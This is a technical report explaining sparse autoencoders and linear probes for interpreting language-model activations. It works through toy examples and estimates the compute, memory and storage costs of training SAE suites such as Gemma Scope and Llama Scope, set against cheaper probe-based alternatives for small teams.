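# The cost of training sparse autoencoders on large corpora, and the cheaper alternatives open to small research teams

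## What sparse autoencoders and linear probes are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into many separate directions. People can interpret a good share of these directions as concepts, such as a particular city or an error in a piece of code. Researchers don't have to name the concepts beforehand, so an SAE can reveal ones they had not thought to look for. Searching this broadly is expensive, because the full set of directions, called a dictionary, must be very large to cover much of what a production-scale model represents, and training it requires activity recorded on text about as varied as the model's own training data. Few groups can afford this. A linear probe is far cheaper, but it learns to detect only a single concept, using labelled examples.

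Suppose a small team has one data-centre GPU, such as an Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. It wants a detector that flags when an open model of 8 billion parameters is processing a particular kind of content, such as a request for medical advice. The model might be Llama-3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024 and which *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) still used as its main test model. Because the weights are public, the team can record every number the model computes, but it then has to decide how to use those numbers.

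### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a token of English text averages just under four characters, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's layers process tokens. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts read from a running vector, called the residual stream, and add their results back to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

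In this report, an activation is the residual stream for one token at one layer. A document of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 1,000 activations at layer 15, each with 4,096 entries. Qwen3-8B, another popular open model, has activations of the same length but 36 layers, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Most of the arithmetic for one model thus carries over to the other.

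Looking at the 4,096 entries one by one does not help much. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to mean something. The neurons inside the MLP are more likely to have individual meanings, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Yet they often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

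The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space and stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays low if each feature is rare, since few are then active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored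 all five as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition as far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. It was unclear to Elhage, Hume and colleagues how far their results carry over to real language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, have since reported that neurons are more usable than researchers had assumed. If the hypothesis is even roughly right, though, the 4,096 entries of an activation may hold tens of thousands of features along directions that don't line up with single entries, and reading those features requires a way to find their directions.

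### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE looks for all of them at once. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x, with d entries, into a much longer vector z with n entries. The decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

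x̂ = Dz + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the SAE has learned and what the model represents. The number of latents, n, is the width of the dictionary. The SAE rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value.

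With more latents than dimensions, an SAE could copy its input perfectly and teach nobody anything. Training therefore has to reward sparsity, meaning that only a few latents are active on any one token. The older way is to add a penalty to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high λ turns off more latents and loses information, while a low λ improves the reconstruction but makes the latents harder to read. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) also multiply each latent's value by the length of its direction inside the penalty. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty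 without changing the reconstruction, by making the values smaller and the directions longer.

Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and trained on reconstruction error alone. TopK fixes the sparsity in advance and removes the need to tune λ. Two common variants relax this rule: BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens as long as the average is k, and JumpReLU sets latents to zero if they fall below a learned threshold.

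To train the SAE, the team would run text through the frozen language model, collect the activations at one layer and adjust E, D, b and c by gradient descent. Training uses no labels and produces numbered directions without names, so someone has to work out afterwards what each latent responds to, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active. Templeton and colleagues identified latent 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary in this way, as one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

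### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only three entries, x = (1.3, 1.5, 1.0), and the SAE has five latents. Both offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, which is how Gao and colleagues start their training. Each latent's score is then the dot product of x with that latent's direction, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Value under TopK, k = 2 |
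|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.30 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.10 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.00 × (0, 0, 1), or about (1.19, 1.58, 1.00). Its squared error against x is 0.0196. The two latents capture almost all of the activation, but the small part that latent 1 would have supplied is lost.

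With ReLU in place of TopK, latent 1 also stays active and the reconstruction is exact. When the L1 penalty is added, the loss for these three latents, whose directions are perpendicular, is lowest when each value is λ/2 below its score. At λ = 0.3, latent 1 drops to zero, as intended, but latent 4 also falls from 1.98 to 1.83, and latent 3 from 1.00 to 0.85. The same two latents are active as under TopK, but the squared error is more than three times as large. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for dropping the penalty.

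### How researchers describe an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. In the example it is 2 by construction. Koriagin and colleagues set it to 32 for most of their SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B, and the three Claude SAEs of Templeton and colleagues averaged fewer than 300.

Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of a very lazy method, which predicts the average activation x̄ every time:

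explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Both sums run over a large sample of activations. If the average activation in the toy case were (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the lazy method would have a squared error of 1.89 on x, against 0.0196 for the SAE, so the SAE would explain about 99% of the variation on that token. Real SAEs explain much less. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, after training on 1.28 billion tokens, Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs explained 65% of the variation with about 16,000 latents and 72% with about 128,000. This improvement is part of a regular pattern that researchers express as scaling laws.

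Explained variance means little without the L0. In the same study, a JumpReLU SAE with about 32,000 latents explained 0.76 of the variance where a TopK one explained 0.68, but it had about 100 latents active per token instead of 32. High explained variance is also not the goal in itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly but would be of no interest, since it would hold a separate entry for each activation. Still, the part that an SAE fails to explain can matter a good deal. When Gao and colleagues fed the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE back into GPT-4, its predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

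Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Researchers usually count a latent as dead if it has been silent for 10 million tokens. Latent 2 in the example would die if the first entry of the activations were never negative. Dead latents take up memory and computation but detect nothing, so a dictionary's nominal width can overstate its number of working latents. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, with 34 million latents, roughly 65% were dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error. Small dictionaries can have almost no dead latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

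### The linear probe

A probe, by contrast, starts with a concept the team has chosen. The team collects texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, runs them through the model and records the activations. Each text has many tokens but the probe takes one vector per text, so researchers usually use the activation of the last token or the average over all tokens. The probe scores each activation x as w·x, where w is a direction with as many entries as x, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers commonly find w in one of two ways.

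The simpler one is the difference of class means,

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places the threshold halfway between the scores of the two means. Nothing here needs an optimiser. Suppose, with three-entry activations again, that μ₊ = (1.2, 1.4, 0.6) and μ₋ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Then w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the two means score 1.84 and 0.84, and the threshold is 1.34. The activation x from the earlier example scores 1.98, so the probe flags it. This w is also exactly the direction of latent 4. When things go well, an SAE and a probe can arrive at the same direction, one without labels and the other with them.

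The second way is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + a))

and chooses w and the offset a to minimise the sum of −[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] over the training examples, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Researchers normally add a penalty on large weights, so that the probe does not fit accidents of a small training set.

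*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a hypothetical case to explain why the two methods can disagree. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. If the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements, it cancels out of the difference of means, which then points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w away from the unrelated feature, because that feature adds noise to the scores. The tilt helps to classify similar data, but w no longer points along the truth direction. In the paper's experiments on true and false statements, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but the difference of means found directions that had more influence on the model's output. On other concepts logistic regression is the better classifier. *Understanding Unreliability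 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives reason to expect this where the class means are a poor guide to the boundary.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.3, the positive scores higher in four of the six possible pairs and the AUROC is 0.67. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones in Twitter posts. At the deeper layers of two large models, difference-of-means probes reached an AUROC of about 0.8 and logistic regression probes reached 0.85 to 0.9.

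AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not measure how many false alarms the team will get. If one message in 1,000 is positive and a detector flags 5% of the negatives, there will be about 50 false alarms for each real case. Probes with similar AUROCs can also behave differently. On a second dataset, from Reddit, Yao and colleagues found that the two kinds of probe scored almost the same, but the 20% of examples that one ranked as most rhetorical overlapped little with the other's top 20%.

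A k-sparse SAE probe combines the two methods, so it needs both labels and a dictionary. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, pass labelled activations through an existing SAE, pick the k latents whose average values differ most between the two classes, and fit a logistic regression on those alone. (This k is the number of latents the classifier may use and is unrelated to the k in TopK.) SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, scores dictionaries partly by how accurate these probes are at small k. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the reasoning is that high accuracy means concepts line up with small numbers of latents.

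### One direction or many

A probe on Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 weights and a threshold. An SAE with 131,072 latents on the same activations has about 1.07 billion weights. The team with one GPU would be training nearly all of them for concepts it has no use for, and the SAE may still lack a latent for the one concept it needs.

A probe's weakness is that it learns whatever separates the labelled examples, even if that isn't the intended concept. In an example from Marks and Tegmark, sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y" tend to be true when the two names are closely associated, so a probe trained only on such sentences may learn the association instead. Adding negated sentences ("is not in") to the training data removes this correlation, but the team has to think of adding them and has to know beforehand which concept to label. Each new concept also requires new labels and a new probe,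 whereas a team with an SAE can search the same dictionary for another latent.

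## What one sparse autoencoder costs to train, and what whole suites have cost

The team with one H100 can train an SAE on its 8-billion-parameter model overnight. It could not train an SAE as wide as the largest ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, even with unlimited time, because the SAE's weights and the data structures needed for training would not fit in the GPU's memory. Most of the difference comes from four numbers: the parameter count of the base model (N), the length of its activations (d), the width of the dictionary (n) and the number of tokens in the training text (T).

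### The arithmetic for one token

To produce an activation, the base model has to process the token. Using a weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a language model spends about 2 FLOPs per parameter on each token. The team reads the residual stream at mid-depth and can stop the model there, which leaves about 4 billion parameters and 8 billion FLOPs per token. (Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of their parameters, and then only that part counts.)

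The SAE then has to learn from the activation. Its encoder and decoder each have d × n weights, so applying both takes 4dn FLOPs. The gradients take about twice as much again, because training uses each matrix in two further multiplications: one finds how its weights should change, and the other passes the error back through it. The total is

SAE step = 12 × d × n FLOPs per token

With d = 4,096 and n = 131,072 this is 6.4 billion FLOPs, a little less than the base model needs.

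Twelve is a slight overestimate, since nothing below the encoder is being trained and backpropagation could stop there, but it fits a published measurement well. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained SAEs on its open Gemma 2 models. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, one training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's own AI processors. The paper puts this at 50.8% of the chips' maximum throughput. If the SAE was one for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, the formula gives 52%.

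For 1 billion tokens, the team therefore needs 8.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for the base model and 6.4 × 10¹⁸ for the SAE, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ in total. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that peak, one H100 finishes the run in about 10 hours, which costs about $20 if it rents for $2 an hour. Rental prices vary a lot, so GPU-hours are the more reliable figure, but $2 an hour is a convenient rate for comparing the costs below.

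All this assumes dense arithmetic, which multiplies every latent by its direction even when the latent is zero. When only 32 of 131,072 latents are active, most of the decoder's multiplications are by zero, and specialised code can skip them.

### Memory and disks

Researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight. In full precision, each number takes 4 bytes. A weight, its gradient and its two averages thus take 16 bytes, and since the SAE has 2dn weights,

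training state = 32 × d × n bytes

The team's SAE needs 17 GB. The whole base model takes another 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, and the latent values for a batch of 4,096 tokens take about 2 GB. The total of about 35 GB fits comfortably into 80 GB. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) confirms that a single Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size if the activations don't have to be stored on disk first.

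If they do, the disks become a problem of their own. At 2 bytes per number, one activation takes 8 kilobytes, which He and colleagues put at some 4,000 times the size of the text it came from. For T tokens,

stored activations = T × d × bytes per number

so 1 billion tokens at one layer take 8.2 TB. Reading them back quickly enough is also hard, because an SAE has only two layers and gets through its data fast. Lieberum and colleagues needed more than 1 GiB per second to keep a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B busy.

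Shuffling the activations adds engineering work. Activations from the same document resemble each other, and an SAE that sees them in their original order may learn patterns that come from the order alone. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes how the company's shuffling method changed as its data grew. Shuffling was trivial while the data fitted on one GPU. The team then split the work into jobs that each read all of the data and wrote out part of it, which took hours at first and later days. By the time of its 2023 work on a small transformer, the team had 100 billion activations of 1 KB each, or 100 TB. It switched to shuffling in several passes, each of which breaks a shuffle into a hundred smaller ones, until the pieces fit in memory. The technique is standard, but the team still had to build it, and the company describes engineering as one of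 the main bottlenecks in interpretability. Its interpretability team had 18 people then and was looking for at least five more senior engineers.

He et al. avoid storing activations on disk. Their program runs the base model until a buffer in memory is full, shuffles the buffer, trains the SAE on half of the activations, and then refills the buffer. The drawback is that training another SAE at the same place in the model, say with a different width, requires computing the same activations again.

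Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once, and they expect this to hold in general. I would expect regenerating to be cheaper for a team that rents its hardware, so it is worth calculating both costs.

At $2 per H100-hour, regenerating the 8.2 TB of activations takes 5.6 hours and costs about $11. If cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them costs about $160 a month. Storage is cheaper only if the team would otherwise regenerate the same activations about fifteen times within the month. It might make sense for a company that has cheap disks of its own and hundreds of SAEs to train on the same data.

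### Wider dictionaries and a larger model

Suppose the team wants 16.8 million latents, about the width of the largest GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues. Teams usually want this many to cover rare concepts broadly. The table gives the cost of training on 1 billion tokens at both widths, and does the same for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, published for this model, lists 64 layers and activations of 5,120 entries. The calculations assume that every token uses all 27 billion parameters.

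| | 8B model, 131,072 latents | 8B model, 16.8 million latents | 27B model, 131,072 latents | 27B model, 16.8 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to mid-depth (FLOPs) | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| SAE steps (FLOPs) | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| H100-hours at 40% utilization | 10 | 585 | 25 | 740 |
| Training state | 17 GB | 2.2 TB | 21 GB | 2.7 TB |
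| Stored activations, 16-bit | 8.2 TB | 8.2 TB | 10.2 TB | 10.2 TB |

On the 8B model, the SAE step for the wide dictionary costs about 100 times as much as running the base model up to that layer. The two costs are equal at roughly 160,000 latents, and the SAE accounts for most of the total above that width. On the 27B model they are equal at about 440,000 latents, so a larger base model makes a narrow SAE much more expensive to train but adds only about a quarter to the cost of a very wide one.

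Memory is the harder limit. Holding the 2.2 TB training state alone takes 28 H100s, and storing all the latent values for one batch of 4,096 tokens would take another 275 GB. The team therefore can't run the job on one GPU for 585 hours instead, at least not with ordinary full-precision training.

A billion tokens would also be few for a dictionary of this size. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their SAEs with about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those with about a million. Training the 16.8-million-latent SAE on the 8B model with 16 billion tokens would take about 9,300 H100-hours, or about $19,000 at $2 an hour. That is a lot for one dictionary at one layer, and it excludes failed runs and the cost of trying several levels of sparsity.

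### Every layer and site

Each SAE covers one site in a model. Researchers who want to trace how a model gets from its input to its output need SAEs at many sites, usually three per layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both. For a 32-layer model, that is 96 SAEs.

If all 96 SAEs are trained on activations from the same run of the base model, the suite costs about 44 times as much as the single SAE, rather than 96 times. One full forward pass over 1 billion tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and yields the activations for every layer and site. Training the 96 SAEs, at 131,072 latents each, takes another 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The suite therefore needs about 445 H100-hours, or under $1,000. Training it at five levels of sparsity takes about 2,200 H100-hours.

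Sharing activations between SAEs means storing them until each SAE has trained on them, which takes 790 TB of disk space. Training all 96 SAEs at once avoids this storage but needs 1.6 TB of GPU memory for the training state alone. A small team can train a few at a time and rerun the base model for each group, which takes more computing but less hardware.

### What small runs have cost

Training six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, costs about a dollar, including generating the activations. Each SAE has about 16,000 latents and a different level of sparsity, and all six train on the same 200 million tokens. The formulas give a roughly consistent estimate of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 45 minutes on an H100. A run this size is big enough to test a new SAE design, though a dictionary this narrow covers little of what the model represents.

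Academic papers mostly stay at this width and use somewhat more text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents on roughly 500 million tokens each, using two A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. Training 30 SAEs took 17 hours for Gemma-2-2B, 37 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 60 for Gemma-2-9B, or 1.1, 2.5 and 4 GPU-hours per SAE, counting both GPUs. Training the Gemma-2-9B SAEs in 30 separate runs would have required both GPUs to run near their theoretical peak for all 60 hours, which real programs don't manage, so many of the SAEs probably shared the language model's forward passes.

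Testing the SAEs took longer than training them. For Gemma-2-2B, the six SAEBench tests that Wang and colleagues timed took 54 minutes per SAE on the same two GPUs, against 34 minutes of training. For Gemma-2-9B, testing took 138 minutes and training 120. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce duplicated and missing latents, reports about one GPU-hour of testing per SAE, half of it for measuring reconstruction quality. All the training experiments in that paper took 300 hours on an Nvidia H800. A study that follows SAEs through training has to test each one repeatedly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained 16 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for its comparison across training and tested 232 snapshots of them.

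Two 2026 papers trained SAEs on versions of the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, but one used about 14 times as much GPU time as the other. *SAEPO* (2026) uses an SAE to decide which parts of a model's answer deserve credit during reinforcement learning. It trained one SAE for both mathematics and code in 8.1 GPU-hours, and running that SAE added at most 1.4% to each training step of the language model. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses an SAE to select training data, took 116 A100-hours to train its SAE. That SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension, or about 131,000 in total, and its training corpus was 80 GB.

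The second run used few GPU-hours for that much text. Eighty gigabytes is about 20 billion tokens, and dense training on all of them would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is the theoretical maximum for four A100s over the 29 hours the run lasted (116 A100-hours). Training runs don't reach that maximum, so either the SAE saw only part of the corpus or the software skipped some of the dense arithmetic. The same paper's SAE for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 352 A100-hours, three times as many, although the model is slightly smaller and the corpus and the ratio of latents to entries were the same. The formulas give the necessary arithmetic, but GPU time also depends on how well the software uses the GPUs.

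Modest hardware can also train SAEs on larger base models, as long as the SAEs stay small. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained 36 SAEs for each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, covering six layers at six levels of sparsity. They used 150 million tokens per SAE and, depending on the model, two A800s or between one and six H100s. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two H200s, with 141 GB of memory each, for its largest base model, Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights alone take 140 GB at 16-bit precision.

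These costs are low mainly because the dictionaries are small and trained on few tokens. Going from 16,000 latents and 500 million tokens to a million latents and 16 billion tokens multiplies the computation for the SAE itself by about 2,000.

### What the large suites have cost

Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) is the best-documented example of that larger scale. It covers three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, plus a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Including versions with different sparsity, the suite has more than 2,000 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Producing it took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 PiB of storage for activations, at 4 bytes per number.

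The blog post that announced the suite, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the compute as about 15% of what was used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute a larger model used to produce labels for that training. This agrees with the figure of 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, so 15% of its total is about 6.5 × 10²².

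The formula for the SAE step gives nearly the same total. Lieberum and colleagues list the width, sites and token count of every group of SAEs. Assuming each SAE was trained at about five sparsity levels, the SAE steps add up to roughly 6 × 10²² FLOPs. About half of this went into the SAEs with 131,072 latents across all layers of the 9B model. Another 30% went into those with a million latents, although they cover only six sites in two models. One forward pass over all the text accounts for less than 1%. If each SAE had needed its own pass, the total would have more than doubled, which explains why the researchers wanted to store the activations on disk.

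Training the whole suite took the equivalent of about 45,000 H100 GPU-hours, or $90,000 at $2 an hour, which is within the budget of a well-funded academic group. Storage may be the bigger obstacle. At $20 per terabyte per month, 20 PiB would cost $450,000 a month, so renting it for one week would cost more than all the computing. Google has its own disks and presumably paid much less. Neither figure includes engineers' salaries or the experiments before the final runs.

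Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer and site, and with up to a million at four layers of each model. The release also includes versions for the chat models, initialized from the finished SAEs. The total training compute is less certain. If the trillion parameters saw 8 billion tokens each, as most SAEs in the first suite did, dense training would take about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, similar to the first suite. A parameter count above a trillion would raise this estimate proportionally.

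The suite also includes cross-layer transcoders, which take more compute to train than ordinary SAEs. They learn to reproduce what the MLPs of all layers compute, and a latent in one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The decoder needs a block of weights for each of these connections, which makes 528 blocks for a 32-layer model, against 32 for separate dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues explain that both the parameters and the dense arithmetic therefore grow with the square of the number of layers. They wrote code that skips inactive latents, so that the arithmetic grows roughly linearly, spread the decoder over many devices, and started from single-layer models they had already trained. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For all five sizes they also trained crosscoders,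 which link only four layers and reconstruct the activations themselves, as an SAE does, rather than the MLPs' computation.

Universities have also produced suites. Llama Scope, by He and colleagues at Fudan University and two institutes in Shanghai, has 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1 8B. They cover four positions in each of the 32 layers, at two widths, about 32,000 and 128,000 features. At the fourth position, the SAE is a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. By the formula, the SAE steps take about 720 H100-hours per billion tokens. Because the group generated its activations during training, running the base model could easily have taken more compute than training the SAEs. If each SAE had needed its own passes through the base model, those passes would have added about 1,440 H100-hours per billion tokens. He and colleagues accept some of this repetition to avoid needing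 an industrial lab's disk storage.

The suites of 2026 centre on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen-Scope* has 14 groups of SAEs for seven models. AI Beat (2026) describes one configuration with a dictionary of 81,920 latents at each of 64 layers. Each dictionary takes activations with 5,120 entries and has exactly 100 latents active per token. The 64 dictionaries have 54 billion weights in total, twice as many as a 27-billion-parameter base model. Training them with a shared forward pass would take about 260 H100-hours per billion tokens.

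Suites still tend to cover less of the base model as it gets larger. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a suite for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. It covers all layers and three sites in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only some residual-stream layers in the 8-billion-parameter model.

A suite for a larger model can be cheap if its training text is limited to a narrow subject. The Qwen3.8-27B suite has one SAE with 40,960 latents for each of the model's 64 layers, each trained on only 110 million tokens of code-related text. Training all 64 would take about 17 H100-hours, or $34, if they shared one forward pass. However, the saved activations would take up 72 TB, and the suite's training covers little besides code.

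Working out what the latents respond to takes additional compute. Anthropic's researchers searched 100 million tokens for the passages where each latent is most active and for a random sample where it is less active. Doing this for millions of latents was too much for a single machine, so they split both the text and the dictionary into parts and merged the results. The team's finished SAE with 131,072 latents would take only about 2 GB at 16-bit precision, so one group can pay for the training and many others can download the result.

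### Closed models

An outside team cannot train even an SAE that would cost $1 on an open model if the model it wants to study is closed, as Claude and GPT-4 are. Training requires running the model on chosen text and recording its residual stream, and companies that sell access to closed models over the internet return text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, but not activations. With an open model, a group could rent enough computing to train a suite like Gemma Scope for about $90,000.

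The widest dictionaries that researchers have described were trained on these models, with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4. Lieberum and colleagues point out that this makes it harder for others to build on the work. A reader can study the examples that Templeton and colleagues chose for their Golden Gate Bridge latent, but can't test whether it fires on a new document. Publishing the SAE's weights would not help much, because using them requires activations from the same model.

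Even when a model's weights are open, outside teams may not have access to its training data. Google DeepMind trained its SAEs on text from the same distribution as the Gemma models' pretraining data, which it has not released. He et al. did not have access to Llama's training data and used SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. An outside team can copy the rest of the method, but it has to use substitute text, and the mixture may not be close enough to the original.

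## Why broad coverage needs wide dictionaries and large, varied corpora

Since six small SAEs cost about a dollar, the team with one H100 might train an SAE on ordinary web text and look for a latent that responds to requests for medical advice. Whether the team finds such a latent depends on how often these requests occur in the text and how many latents the dictionary has. An SAE with few latents reduces its error most by using them for common concepts. Covering rare concepts takes a wider dictionary, which needs more training text, and the training cost grows with the product of dictionary width and the amount of text.

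### How common a concept has to be

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million. Even an SAE that large had not separated out a good deal of the information in the model.

The researchers ran a larger test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group. For each name, they gave the model a short prompt and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. The researchers also counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the SAE's training data.

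Common names nearly always had a latent and rare ones mostly did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of alive latents)

The table applies this rule to the three Claude dictionaries.

| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | Even chance at about one mention per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
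| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many working latents. A dictionary of 12.6 million latents would have as many working latents as the largest one if only 7% of its latents were dead, as in the GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues, and it would need only 38% of the arithmetic per token.

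If the rule extends to dictionaries narrower than those Templeton and colleagues tested, an SAE with 16,384 latents has an even chance of covering a concept that occurs once in 16,000 tokens, or in about one of every 16 documents of 1,000 tokens. An SAE with 131,072 latents has the same chance of covering a concept that occurs in one of every 131 documents. Requests for medical advice might be common enough for the wider SAE, depending on the corpus. It's hard to be sure, because the rule comes from single-word names that a text search can count, and a kind of request has no such name.

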